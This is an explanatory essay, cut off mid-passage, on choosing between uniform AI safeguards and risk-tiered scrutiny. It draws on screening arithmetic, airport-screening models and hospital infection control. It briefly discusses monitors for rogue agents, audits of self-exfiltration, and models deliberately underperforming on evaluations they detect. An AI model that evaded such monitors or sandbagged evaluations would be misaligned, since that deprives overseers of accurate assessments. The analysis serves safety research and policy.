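# Uniform safeguards versus risk-stratified scrutiny when deploying AI models

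## The two policies and the arithmetic of choosing between them

An organisation that deploys AI models has to decide how heavily to safeguard them. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as a filter on requests, a monitor that checks a model's actions, a sandbox that cuts a model off from outside systems, or a limit on who gets access. Safeguards cost money, slow people down and block some legitimate work, so it matters where the organisation puts them.

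Under uniform safeguards, every member of a group gets the same protection, regardless of individual test results. Under risk-stratified scrutiny, the organisation sorts members into tiers by estimated risk and applies heavier safeguards to the riskier tiers. A positive result on the sorting test is called a flag. The best-known uniform policy comes from infection control, where health workers handle every patient's blood as if it carried a virus. The best-known stratified policy in AI is the tier system that laboratories such as Anthropic use to classify their models.

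Few organisations follow only one of these policies. A company may run the same filter over every message, which is uniform, and then send only the suspicious ones to a human reviewer, which is stratified. "Uniform" therefore means little unless one specifies the group and the safeguard.

### What an organisation can sort

The most familiar method sorts models by what they can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, above which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three frameworks built this way: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Regulators have used a cruder measure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more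 than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A regulator can count operations without testing the model, but the count is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger.

A developer can also sort models by how they behave, since two equally capable models may differ in misalignment, the tendency to act against what their developers or users intend. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in 16 scenarios, each graded, with 7 or higher meaning that the model had attempted or carried out a clear violation. Several comparison models scored zero in a scenario about self-exfiltration, in which a model might copy itself out of the developer's control. According to the transcripts, these models never considered copying themselves out because they did not notice that a coming shutdown would cut their work short. A more attentive model with the same tendencies could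 therefore score worse.

Developers can also sort users. A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose a developer has checked, and who therefore gets lighter safeguards. *MAIAM* argues that the laboratories' frameworks and the compute rules specify what developers should do as capability rises but barely address who may obtain the capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to assign tiers of access.

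An even finer approach sorts individual messages, or whole runs by an agent (a model that acts by calling software tools). A monitor checks each one and flags some. The volume is huge and nearly all the traffic is harmless, so small error rates do more damage here than anywhere else.

Finally, scrutiny can vary with the setting in which a model runs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer as saying that small or private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that government bodies classify each use by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of errors, with "if-then" triggers that automatically tighten controls when certain capabilities or incidents appear. Settings are easier to check than the other factors. An office can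 find out whether its model can make payments by looking at the permissions it has granted, but it can only estimate the model's dispositions or the user's intentions.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company runs 1,000 deployments and 2% of them are dangerous (the base rate). The company's test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the dangerous deployments, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the harmless ones unflagged.

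| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The four dangerous deployments that the test misses are false negatives, and the 49 harmless ones that it flags are false positives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. About three flags in four are therefore false alarms, even though the test is right about 95% of the harmless deployments. This is not due to a fault in the test. Harmless deployments outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so flagging 5% of the harmless ones produces more flags than catching 80% of the dangerous ones.

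Psychologists use the term base-rate fallacy for the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. People can make this mistake when they interpret an AI monitor's flags. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that go "rogue", compared a language model acting as judge with a cruder detector called StaticGuard. The judge flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones. With 8.1% of the runs rogue, about 60% of its flags were right. StaticGuard flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its flags were right. A company that sorted with StaticGuard would put about 79% of runs in the heavy tier, so it would pay for sorting and still have a nearly uniform policy.

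Even the good result depends on the 8.1% base rate. If a judge with the same error rates were used at a company where one run in a thousand is rogue, its positive predictive value would fall below 2%. Nobody knows the right base rate for most kinds of AI misbehaviour. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct before it happens, uses 8%, which it describes as a rate of malicious user queries used as a proxy for the rate of model misbehaviour. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that catches 75% of bad cases meets that standard only if it flags fewer than 3% of harmless ones.

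Test sets tend to overstate how well monitors perform for the same reason, since their makers fill them with the harmful cases they want to study. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore omits the F1 score, a common measure that changes with the share of harmful cases. It instead reports how many harmful runs a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. This compares monitors more fairly, but 10% would still be a heavy load in practice, since it allows up to 100,000 false alarms a day on a million harmless runs.

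Of the 935 deployments with no flag, four are dangerous. That is 0.43%, roughly a fifth of the original 2%. Whether this risk is low enough to skip extra scrutiny depends on how much harm a dangerous deployment can do.

### When testing pays

Let p be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Let c be the cost of the safeguard on one case and t the cost of testing one case. Let L be the harm from an unguarded dangerous case, and e the share of that harm that the safeguard removes. The average cost per case is then:

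- with no safeguards at all, pL;
- with uniform safeguards, c + p(1−e)L;
- with screening, t + c[pSe + (1−p)(1−Sp)] + pSe(1−e)L + p(1−Se)L.

The last expression has four parts. The organisation tests everybody; it pays for the safeguard on every flagged case, rightly flagged or not; it suffers what harm still gets through the safeguard in the dangerous cases it caught; and it suffers the full harm of those it missed. Cancel what the second and third expressions share, and uniform safeguards cost less than screening when

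c × [p(1−Se) + (1−p)Sp] < t + p(1−Se)eL.

The left side is the money that screening saves by not applying the safeguard to unflagged cases. The right side is the cost of the test plus the harm that the safeguard would have prevented in the cases the test missed. The dangerous cases that the test catches do not affect the comparison, because they get the safeguard under either policy.

Take the 1,000 deployments again, with a free test and a safeguard that removes 90% of the harm. Screening spares the company 935 safeguards and lets through four dangerous cases, in each of which the safeguard would have prevented 0.9L. So uniform safeguards are cheaper once 3.6L exceeds 935c, that is, once L is more than about 260 times c. Screening in turn has to beat doing nothing. It buys 65 safeguards and prevents 16 × 0.9L of harm, which is worthwhile once L is more than about 4.5 times c. Three values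 of L, with all costs in units of c, show how the ranking moves:

| Harm from one dangerous case | No safeguards | Screening | Uniform safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **40** | 76 | 1,004 |
| 100 | 2,000 | **625** | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,665 | **3,000** |

The limits follow from the break-even chance, c/(eL): a safeguard is worth applying to a case if the chance that the case is dangerous is higher than this. A flag raises the chance of danger from 2% to 25%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.43%. When L is 260 times c, the break-even chance is also 0.43%. Above that ratio, the company should apply the safeguard even to unflagged deployments, so the test cannot change the right decision. Doctors reason the same way about tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* advises treatment without a further test when even a negative result would leave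 the patient's probability of disease above the level that justifies treatment.

The rule is a version of one that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out for medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they held the harms and benefits fixed and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

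*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the algebra step by step. C is the cost of treating a healthy person, B is the cost of failing to treat a sick one, and T is the cost of the test. Expressed as odds, the upper threshold is (C·Sp − T) / (B(1−Se) + T) and the lower one is (C(1−Sp) + T) / (B·Se − T). With C = c, T = t and B = eL − c, these are the same limits as before, stated in terms of the base rate. If L is 100 times c and the test is the free one from the example, a company should do nothing when its base rate is below about 0.07%, guard everything when the rate is above about 5%, and screen in between.

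That one disease and one drug can call for all three courses is clear from a study of malaria in rural Burkina Faso. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five and 0.14% of older patients, and allowed for one death per 10,000 treatments. They first counted deaths only:

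- In the rainy season a feverish young child has a 63% chance of malaria, far above an upper threshold of 3.2%. The nurse should treat without testing.
- An older patient in the same season has a 25% chance, between thresholds of 3% and 60.9%. The nurse should test.
- In the dry season the older patient's chance is 1.7%, just under a lower threshold of 1.8%. The nurse should do neither.

International guidance at the time was that nurses should test every feverish patient first. When Bisoffi and colleagues counted money as well as deaths, testing older patients in the rainy season was no longer worthwhile, because a test was worth at most 0.64 euros there and cost 0.71. Raising the price of a test always moves the two thresholds closer together, until there is no level of risk at which testing is the best choice. In the example of the 1,000 deployments, this happens when the test costs about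 74% as much as the safeguard. An AI evaluation may therefore be worth skipping if it takes weeks of expert time and the safeguard takes little effort to switch on.

A more accurate test, by contrast, widens the gap. If the sensitivity in the example falls from 80% to 50%, the company misses ten dangerous deployments instead of four, and uniform safeguards become the cheapest option once L is 105 times c, rather than 260 times. With no test, the company would switch directly from guarding nothing to guarding everything when L is about 56 times c.

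A sensitivity as low as 50% is quite possible when the misbehaviour being tested for is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would give none in a set of test prompts. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, the probability is 0.5% if the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, 59.4% if once in 1,000, and 94.9% if once in 10,000. If any harmful answer counts as a flag, the test's sensitivity is over 99% for the first model, 41% for the second and 5% for the third. A test that flags 5% of the dangerous models and also 5% of the harmless ones does not help the developer tell them apart.

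Kaur's rule for releasing a model uses the same inputs as Pauker and Kassirer's. The developer releases the model if, after the evaluation, the odds that it is unsafe are no greater than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds, considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and wants to tell an unsafe model from one that causes harm half as often. If the unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 prompts, 915 prompts without harm are enough to justify release. If it would cause harm once in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. A clean test must therefore include more prompts to justify lighter treatment when the harm is more severe or rarer.

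The model behind all these figures is simple, and its assumptions do not consistently favour either policy. One assumption is that c is constant, so the thousandth safeguard costs as much as the first. In practice, software often gets cheaper per case once it is built, which helps uniform policies, but they become harder to sustain with human reviewers, who get slower and more careless as the queue grows. Another assumption is that the safeguard works as well on the cases the test misses as on those it catches, which is doubtful where a skilled attacker can evade both the test and the safeguard. If the safeguard removed only 45% of the harm in the missed cases, uniform safeguards would not be worth their cost in the example until L reached about 520 times c.

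The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody can game the test. Unlike patients taking a blood test, people who mean harm study the filters they face, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect. In either case, a sensitivity measured without such gaming will be too high. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, also describes substitution, in which attackers switch to something the safeguard doesn't cover. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose. Harcourt uses the example to warn against racial profiling, which may detect more attacks at first and invite dangerous substitutions later. But metal detectors screen every passenger alike, so the example also shows that uniform safeguards offer no protection against an adversary who moves to a target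 outside them.

### Many cases at small risk

Sorting by risk can work poorly even when the risk estimates are right and nobody is cheating. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why in 1985, writing about disease prevention. He contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the most susceptible individuals, with a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk. The high-risk strategy comes naturally to doctors because it offers help to people who have a reason to want it and uses scarce time where each hour does the most good. Its weakness is that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

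Rose's clearest example was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore 51% of the affected ones. Mothers aged 40 and over had a risk about twenty times as high but accounted for only 13% of cases, so a test that flagged mothers in that age group would have a sensitivity of 13%. Heart disease showed a similar pattern. In a British prevention trial, men with both risk factors and early signs of a poor blood supply to the heart had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, against 4% for all men. These high-risk men made up 2% of the men and had 12% of the heart attacks.

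The same arithmetic applies to deployments. Ten advanced models with a 5% chance each of a serious incident will produce half an incident on average, and 990 ordinary models with a 0.1% chance each will produce about one. An organisation that applies safeguards only to the ten advanced models does nothing to prevent about two thirds of the expected incidents.

Rose could fairly count cases because one heart attack is much like another. But an incident with the most capable AI model may be a hundred times worse than one with an ordinary model. If so, the ten models carry nearly all the expected harm, and the high-risk strategy is right. Tiers therefore have to be compared by the number of cases multiplied by the harm of each.

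Rose also acknowledged drawbacks to treating everybody. A measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it, so people have little reason to cooperate. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Small side effects can also outweigh small benefits. In a trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications occurred in only about one person per 1,000 a year. Rose therefore trusted mass measures that remove an unnatural exposure, such as smoking, more than those that add a new intervention. In the inequality, c has to include any damage the safeguard does, and a small error in c adds up to a large one when an organisation applies the safeguard a thousand times. Rose thought the two strategies were not usually in competition and expected many diseases to keep needing both.

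### Dividing a fixed number of checks

The comparison so far assumes that an organisation can apply the safeguard to as many cases as it likes, but some safeguards have limited capacity. A team that can read 200 conversations a day has to decide which 200 to read and how strongly to base that choice on estimated risk.

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, William Press (2009) modeled airport security screening of a population containing a single offender. The authorities know each person's probability p_i of being the offender. They check people one at a time and may check the same person again, because the checkpoints keep no record. Let q_i be the chance that any given check falls on person i. If person i is the offender, it takes 1/q_i checks on average to find them, so the expected number of checks overall is the sum of p_i/q_i.

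If the authorities ignore what they know and check N people at random, with q_i = 1/N for each person, the sum is N. If they check strictly in proportion to risk, with q_i = p_i, every term is 1 and the sum is again N, so using the risk information this way is no better than checking at random. Such a policy, Press writes in the paper, "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals" who happen to look suspicious (quoted in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, a 2009 post on Bruce Schneier's security blog).

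The best choice lies between the two. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, another blog post on the paper, gives the derivation. The goal is to minimise the sum of p_i/q_i while the q_i add up to 1. The standard method, a Lagrange multiplier λ, requires p_i/q_i² to equal λ for everybody, so q_i must be proportional to the square root of p_i. Someone with nine times the risk should get three times the checks. The expected number of checks is then the square of the sum of the square roots of the p_i.

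Take 100 people, one of whom has a 50% chance of being the offender while the other 99 share the remaining 50% equally. If checks are made in proportion to risk, half of them go to the suspect. Finding the offender then takes two checks on average if the suspect is guilty and 198 if not, because half the checks are wasted and the rest are spread over 99 people. The overall average is 100, the same as for checking at random. If checks are instead made in proportion to the square root of risk, the suspect gets about 9% of them. Finding the offender then takes 11 checks on average if the suspect is guilty and 109 if not, for an overall average of about 60.

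The result depends on the authorities having no record of whom they have cleared. With records, they can start with the prime suspect and work through the others once each, which takes 26 checks on average in the example. Press also compares the two methods, calling the one with perfect records "authoritarian" and the one without them "democratic", and finds that the gap is often modest. Where the risk is spread evenly over some subset of the population, the square-root rule needs only about twice as many checks.

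The advantage of records shrinks further when a check can fail. If an examiner recognises the offender only some of the time, even the best ordered search has to check some people again. Press shows that checks should then be allocated in proportion to the square root of p_i divided by the chance of recognition, which favours people whose guilt is harder to recognise. The formula assumes that each check is independent. An AI monitor that misses a certain trick once will probably miss it again, so repeated checks by the same monitor are worth less than the formula implies.

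The statistician Xiao-Li Meng raised a more basic objection to Press's goal. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) points out that Press minimises the time it takes to find an offender, as if the offender could pass through the airport again and again. A bomber needs to get through only once, so the checkpoint should minimise the probability of escape on that occasion. The obvious policy of checking the highest-risk people, as many as capacity allows, does this.

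Meng illustrates the point with 880 people and 220 checks. Forty of them each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. Checking at random lets the attacker through 75% of the time. The square-root rule reduces this to 33.75%, and checking the 220 highest-risk people reduces it to 15%.

The ranking changes over many rounds of checking. An organisation that checks the same 220 people in every round never checks the rest, so its chance of missing the attacker stays at 15%. Meng proves that as the number of rounds grows, the plan with the lowest probability of escape approaches checking everybody at the same rate. On the figures above, after 20 rounds uniform checking leaves a 0.3% chance that the attacker has never been checked. The square-root rule leaves 0.7%, because it checks the 640 low-risk people too rarely.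 The best possible plan still does about three times better than uniform checking, which needs no information about risk, but it requires knowing everyone's risk exactly.

AI developers face both situations. A model that could do irreversible damage on its first day is like Meng's bomber, so checks before release should focus on the most dangerous candidates. Audits of everyday conversations are closer to Press's checkpoint, because a user who passes one audit can start something harmful the next day, and the auditors will sample again. Meng also warns that under any scheme except the uniform one, offenders who learn where the checks are thin can go there, making the probabilities behind the scheme out of date.

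## Universal precautions against blood-borne infection

Until the mid-1980s, American hospitals sorted patients by infection. In 1970 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public-health agency, issued a manual with seven isolation categories, one of them for infections carried in the blood. Staff put a colour-coded card on the patient's door, bed or chart and followed the instructions on it. Garner (1996) reports in *Guidelines for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals* that 93% of hospitals had adopted the system by the mid-1970s, although nobody had measured what it cost or whether it prevented infections. A 1983 revision widened the blood category to include AIDS patients, but staff still took special precautions only when somebody knew or suspected that a patient was infected.

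That arrangement broke down when hospital staff began to catch HIV from needles and blood on their skin. In November 1985, CDC's *Recommendations for Preventing Transmission of Infection with Human T-Lymphotropic Virus Type III* (an early name for HIV) told hospitals to take the same precautions whether or not they knew a patient was infected. CDC used hepatitis B as its worst case. A needlestick from a hepatitis B carrier infected the worker 6% to 30% of the time, compared with less than 1% for HIV, so precautions strict enough for hepatitis B should also stop HIV.

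CDC's *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* (1987) set out the policy in full under the name "universal precautions". Its premise was that a medical history and examination cannot reliably identify every infected patient. Staff were to wear gloves when touching anyone's blood, cover their eyes and mouths when blood might splash, and drop used needles into puncture-resistant containers without recapping them. Hospitals no longer needed warning labels on infected samples or the separate isolation category for blood.

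The precautions are the same for every patient but vary by task. A nurse taking a pulse needs no gloves, while a surgeon needs gloves, a mask and often goggles. A 1988 update excluded urine, sputum, sweat and several other fluids unless they contained visible blood. Hospitals had in effect stopped trying to identify which patients carried a virus and instead identified which tasks brought workers into contact with blood, which is easier. *Risk and Management of Blood-Borne Infections in Health Care Workers* (Beltrami, Williams and colleagues, 2000) cites an Atlanta study in which surgeons' blood contacts were more likely under three conditions that a surgical team can observe without a laboratory: emergencies, operations longer than an hour, and patient blood loss of more than 250 ml.

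In 1991 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made universal precautions compulsory. Its rule requires employers to offer hepatitis B vaccine to exposed staff, write a plan for controlling exposure, train staff every year and adopt equipment and working methods that reduce contact with blood.

### How many infections staff missed

Sorting patients by known infection would have missed most HIV cases in the emergency department of Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Kelen, Fritz and colleagues (1988), in *Unrecognized Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients*, tested blood from 2,302 consecutive adults there. They found HIV in 119 (5.2%), only 27 of whom had arrived with a known, symptomatic infection. Relying on what staff already knew would therefore have identified 23% of the infected patients (its sensitivity). Of the 2,275 patients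 not known to be infected, 4.0% carried the virus, which is too close to the overall rate of 5.2% to justify treating them without gloves.

Sorting patients by risk factors, such as injecting drugs, did somewhat better, but only where staff knew about them. The clinical team established risk status for 29% of patients. Of the 276 patients with an identified risk factor, 13% had HIV, compared with none of the 102 who reported no risk factors, though finding no infections in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. About 50 of the 1,616 patients whose risk status was unknown had HIV, and they accounted for more than half of all the unrecognised infections.

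That hospital was in a city with a lot of HIV, but other hospitals showed the same pattern. Beltrami and colleagues describe a CDC study of six emergency departments in and around New York, Chicago and Baltimore. Staff were unaware of about 70% of HIV infections in the three inner-city hospitals and 40% to 90% in the three suburban ones. Hepatitis B is also hard to spot, because half or more of newly infected adults have no symptoms and chronic carriers often have none either.

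### The argument for testing patients

Staff could not guess who was infected, but a blood test might identify those patients. Personnel in some hospitals wanted to test patients before major surgery and in intensive care, where workers are exposed to the most blood. They proposed that with infected patients, surgeons could stop passing sharp instruments from hand to hand, close wounds with staples instead of needles, cut with an electric current rather than a scalpel, and wear uncomfortable gowns that blood cannot soak through. CDC warned that some of these techniques could prolong an operation and harm the patient. They were therefore poorly suited to a uniform rule, and a test that identified the patients who warranted them would have been useful.

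CDC put the HIV test's sensitivity at 99% or more in people infected for at least 12 weeks, and its specificity at about 99%. But HIV was rare in many hospitals. Among patients having elective surgery in suburban Baltimore, for example, 0.4% were infected. Testing 10,000 such patients would produce about 40 true positives and 100 false ones, which the laboratory would then have to separate with a second, more specific test. CDC gave this as one reason against routine testing in its 1985 recommendations, and added that results would come too late for emergencies and for patients who stayed only briefly.

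The standard test can also miss recent infections, because it looks for antibodies, which usually take 6 to 12 weeks to appear. In *Unsuspected primary human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection in seronegative emergency department patients*, Clark, Kelen and Henrard (1994) measured this gap by also testing for a viral protein. Of 2,300 emergency patients, 180 had confirmed antibodies and six more were in the window period, before antibodies could confirm the infection. Doctors had recognised none of these six infections. Antibody testing would still have found 180 of the 186 infections, or 97%, so the window period was a much smaller problem than the lack of a test result in an emergency. But the six patients had large amounts of virus in their blood, and a negative result could have made staff careless with them.

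HIV was also only one of the viruses staff could catch. *Literature reviews*, a digest for hospital staff, describes a 1992 study of surgical patients in Valhalla, New York, in which HIV testing alone would have found only 24% of those with a blood-borne infection. Hepatitis C infects about 1.8% of workers after a needlestick from a carrier. There was no test for it until researchers identified the virus in 1989, but even before then, staff who wore gloves for every patient had some protection from it.

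Testing also helps only if people act differently because of the result. Gerberding and colleagues (1990) examined this at San Francisco General Hospital, where observers recorded 1,307 operations. According to Beltrami and colleagues, blood touched a member of staff in 6.4% of them, and a sharp instrument injured someone in 1.3%. Surgical teams that knew a patient had HIV, or was at high risk of it, had exposures just as often as teams that did not. CDC had similarly noted in 1985 that needlestick injuries kept happening even with patients known to be infected. The San Francisco study suggests that knowledge alone did not make surgeons safer, but because it was observational, it cannot show how much the special surgical techniques would have helped if every team had used them on infected patients.

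CDC never ruled out testing. About 280 of more than 6,000 acute-care hospitals had reported three quarters of all AIDS cases, and CDC accepted in 1985 that hospitals in some areas might reasonably decide to test. In 1987 it left the decision to doctors and individual hospitals, on conditions that included consent, confidentiality and an assurance that infected patients would not get worse care. The last condition matters because a flag can harm the person who receives it, and the simple arithmetic leaves out that harm.

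### What changed once the rule applied to everyone

Wong, Stotka and colleagues (1991), in *Are Universal Precautions Effective in Reducing the Number of Occupational Exposures*, had 277 hospital physicians fill in a daily questionnaire before and after their hospitals adopted universal precautions. The physicians averaged about 8.5 incidents a month involving blood or body fluids in both periods, but their use of barriers such as gloves rose from 54% to 73% of incidents. Direct contacts fell from 5.07 to 2.66 per physician per month.

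*Frequency of nonparenteral occupational exposures to blood and body fluids* (1991) reports a similar drop at another hospital. Staff recalled an average of 35.8 skin contacts with blood in the year before training and 18.1 in the year after. Only 269 people answered the second survey, compared with 559 for the first, but the 200 who answered both reported much the same decline. Neither study had a comparison group, and both relied on staff to report their own exposures. Fear of AIDS was also making people more careful during those years.

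A more serious limitation is that both studies mostly counted the less dangerous kind of exposure. None of the workers in the skin-contact study caught HIV that way, and the researchers put the risk from a single contact with infected blood at no more than 0.04%. If 4% of patients are unrecognised carriers, as in Baltimore, one unprotected contact with a patient of unknown status carries a risk of at most about 1 in 60,000. Needle injuries are far more dangerous because gloves do not stop needles and each injury involving an infected patient carries a risk of about 0.3%. Of the 55 US health workers with documented occupational HIV infections by June 1999, at least 49 had a puncture or cut. Beltrami and colleagues therefore put more weight on safer devices and techniques. At a California teaching hospital, needlestick injuries fell by 60% after the hospital trained staff and placed disposal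 containers within easy reach. These measures also protect workers whichever patient they are treating.

The estimated number of US health workers infected with hepatitis B each year fell from 17,000 in 1983 to 400 in 1995. The infection rate among health workers fell by about 98%, compared with about 59% in the general population. But health workers were also getting vaccinated over those years, and the national figures can't be used to separate the effect of the vaccine from that of gloves. Both were uniform measures, since neither required knowing which patients were infected.

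Critics of the proposed OSHA rule objected that universal precautions were unproven, would cost too much, and protected staff more than patients. A nurse who wears the same gloves from one patient to the next is protected from blood but can carry bacteria between them. Among the objections, Garner cites a 1990 study by Bradley Doebbeling and Richard Wenzel on the direct costs to a teaching hospital. Five years after the final rule, according to Garner, its effect on the cost of care was still undefined.

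### A rule that people only partly follow

A uniform rule requires care even when the danger seems remote, and staff often do not comply. Hoffman's *Universal Precautions* puts nurses' self-reported compliance in earlier studies at 66% to 76%, and people tend to overrate their own compliance. Relias Media's *Better training can boost HCW compliance with UP* describes a survey in which compliance was only 17% among employees working more than 50 hours a week and 25% among those working fewer. More educated staff complied less. Management efforts do not always help. *Literature review* describes a campaign in intensive-care units that used demonstrations, refresher sessions and public posting of the bacteria grown from workers' hands, yet handwashing never rose above 48% in any unit. Staff who had worn gloves often skipped washing, perhaps because the gloves made them feel safe.

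Many workers still sort patients informally. *Medical Education* (2009) describes physicians in particular as practising "selective rather than universal precautions". In a 2019 survey, *Behaviors and Attitudes of Polish Health Care Workers*, almost all respondents admitted that they worked more carefully on patients they knew to have HIV or hepatitis. Such answers may exaggerate how much workers' behaviour varies between patients. In the critical-care study that Hoffman discusses, knowing that a patient was infected only moderately influenced whether nurses followed the rule, and in San Francisco it did not affect exposures.

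A uniform rule can protect staff better than sorting patients by known infection, even if staff often fail to follow it. Staff who take precautions with half their patients, chosen without regard to infection, protect themselves from half of the infected ones. At Johns Hopkins in 1987, a rule limited to known cases would have protected staff from only 23% of patients with HIV, even if everybody had obeyed it. A uniform rule that they followed a quarter of the time would have done slightly better.

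The comparison changes as diagnosis improves. *Improvements in the continuum of HIV care in an inner-city emergency department* reports seven surveys of the same department, in which the undiagnosed share of HIV infections fell from 77% in 1987 to 28% in 1992 and 12% in 2013. By 2013, precautions used only for known cases could have covered 88% of patients with HIV if staff always followed them, more than a uniform rule followed three quarters of the time. This assumes that staff handling needles know of every diagnosis, and it considers only one virus. The infections that remain undiagnosed may also be unusually dangerous. Infection Control Today's *Many ER Patients Test Positive for HIV While in Most Infectious Stage* (2014) reports that nearly a quarter of the HIV-positive patients found by one emergency department's screening programme were in the acute phase, when the virus is most infectious.

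### The second layer

Some hospitals went further than CDC. In 1987 infection-control staff in Seattle and San Diego proposed "body substance isolation", under which workers wore gloves for contact with any patient's moist body substances, including saliva and urine. The system was easy to learn, but treating every patient alike had limits. Gloves don't stop tuberculosis, which travels through the air, and the system also did too little to control whooping cough, which spreads in droplets, or bacteria that survive on dry skin and furniture. Stopping tuberculosis requires respirators for staff and a private room at lower air pressure than the corridor, which no hospital could provide for every patient.

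By the early 1990s hospitals were mixing the systems, and many that claimed to follow one were following the other. The guideline that Garner wrote with CDC's advisory committee in 1996 combined them in two layers. "Standard precautions" apply to every patient and cover blood, broken skin, mucous membranes and all other body fluids except sweat. "Transmission-based precautions" are added for patients with a known or suspected infection that standard precautions cannot contain. There are three types, for infections spread by contact, by droplets or through the air. For example, a patient with tuberculosis is placed in an isolation room, and staff also wear gloves to draw the patient's blood.

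Staff can apply the second layer before a laboratory confirms an infection. The guideline lists groups of symptoms that strongly suggest particular infections, and staff take the matching precautions until they have a diagnosis. This is stratification with a deliberately low threshold for flagging a patient, because a false alarm means a few days in a private room, while a missed case can infect a ward. If the sorting fails, staff still take the standard precautions. In the older system, they took no special precautions with a patient who had no diagnosis.

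CDC's *Guideline for Isolation Precautions* (2007) reaffirmed standard precautions as the foundation of care in hospitals, nursing homes and home care, and kept the three added types of precaution. It remains unsettled whether some infections need more than standard precautions. Since 2007, hospitals have also run trials of decolonisation, which removes bacteria from the skin and nose, to compare treating everyone with treating only known carriers.

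### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

Wearing gloves with every patient made sense because gloves cost little per patient, most carriers were hidden, and an infection could kill. AI models that misbehave are probably also hard to identify, at least when the misbehaviour is very rare. Kaur calculated that a few hundred test prompts will usually miss it. Severity varies much more than it did with HIV, because a model that drafts emails can do less damage than one that runs a company's servers.

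Logging an agent's actions or withholding permissions it does not need takes little enough effort to do everywhere, much like wearing gloves, whereas having an expert read every transcript is closer to giving each patient a private room with its own ventilation. Hospitals choose precautions by task instead of by patient, and this approach also works well for AI agents because a company can check an agent's permissions more easily than its dispositions.

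## Hospital trials of treating everyone or only MRSA carriers

The evidence for universal precautions came mostly from surveys without comparison groups. For MRSA, researchers have randomly assigned whole hospitals to treat either every patient or only carriers, which allows a much firmer comparison of the two policies.

MRSA, or methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, is a bacterium that many common antibiotics no longer kill. Most people who have it are carriers, meaning that it lives in their noses and on their skin without making them ill. Carriers can pass it to others, and it can cause serious disease if it gets into a wound or along a catheter. Popovich, Aureden and colleagues (2023) report in *Strategies to prevent methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus transmission and infection in acute-care hospitals* that 9% to 33% of adult carriers in various studies developed an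 MRSA infection. Hospitals miss many carriers because doctors order laboratory cultures mainly for patients who seem ill. Relying on those cultures can understate a hospital's MRSA prevalence by as much as 85%.

Decolonisation removes or suppresses the bacteria before they cause an infection. Staff wash the patient with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, and apply mupirocin, an antibiotic ointment, inside the nose, usually for five days. A hospital can do this for everyone, or it can swab patients' noses first and treat only those who test positive.

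### The REDUCE MRSA trial

Huang, Septimus and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection*, compared three policies in 43 hospitals belonging to the US chain HCA. The trial ran for 18 months, after a year of baseline measurement, and covered 74 adult intensive care units (ICUs) and 74,256 patients. Each hospital followed one policy in all its adult ICUs:

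- **Screen and isolate.** Staff swabbed patients' noses on arrival and took contact precautions, such as gloves and gowns, with carriers. All the hospitals had worked this way before the trial.
- **Screen, isolate and treat carriers.** Staff did the same and also gave carriers five days of decolonisation.
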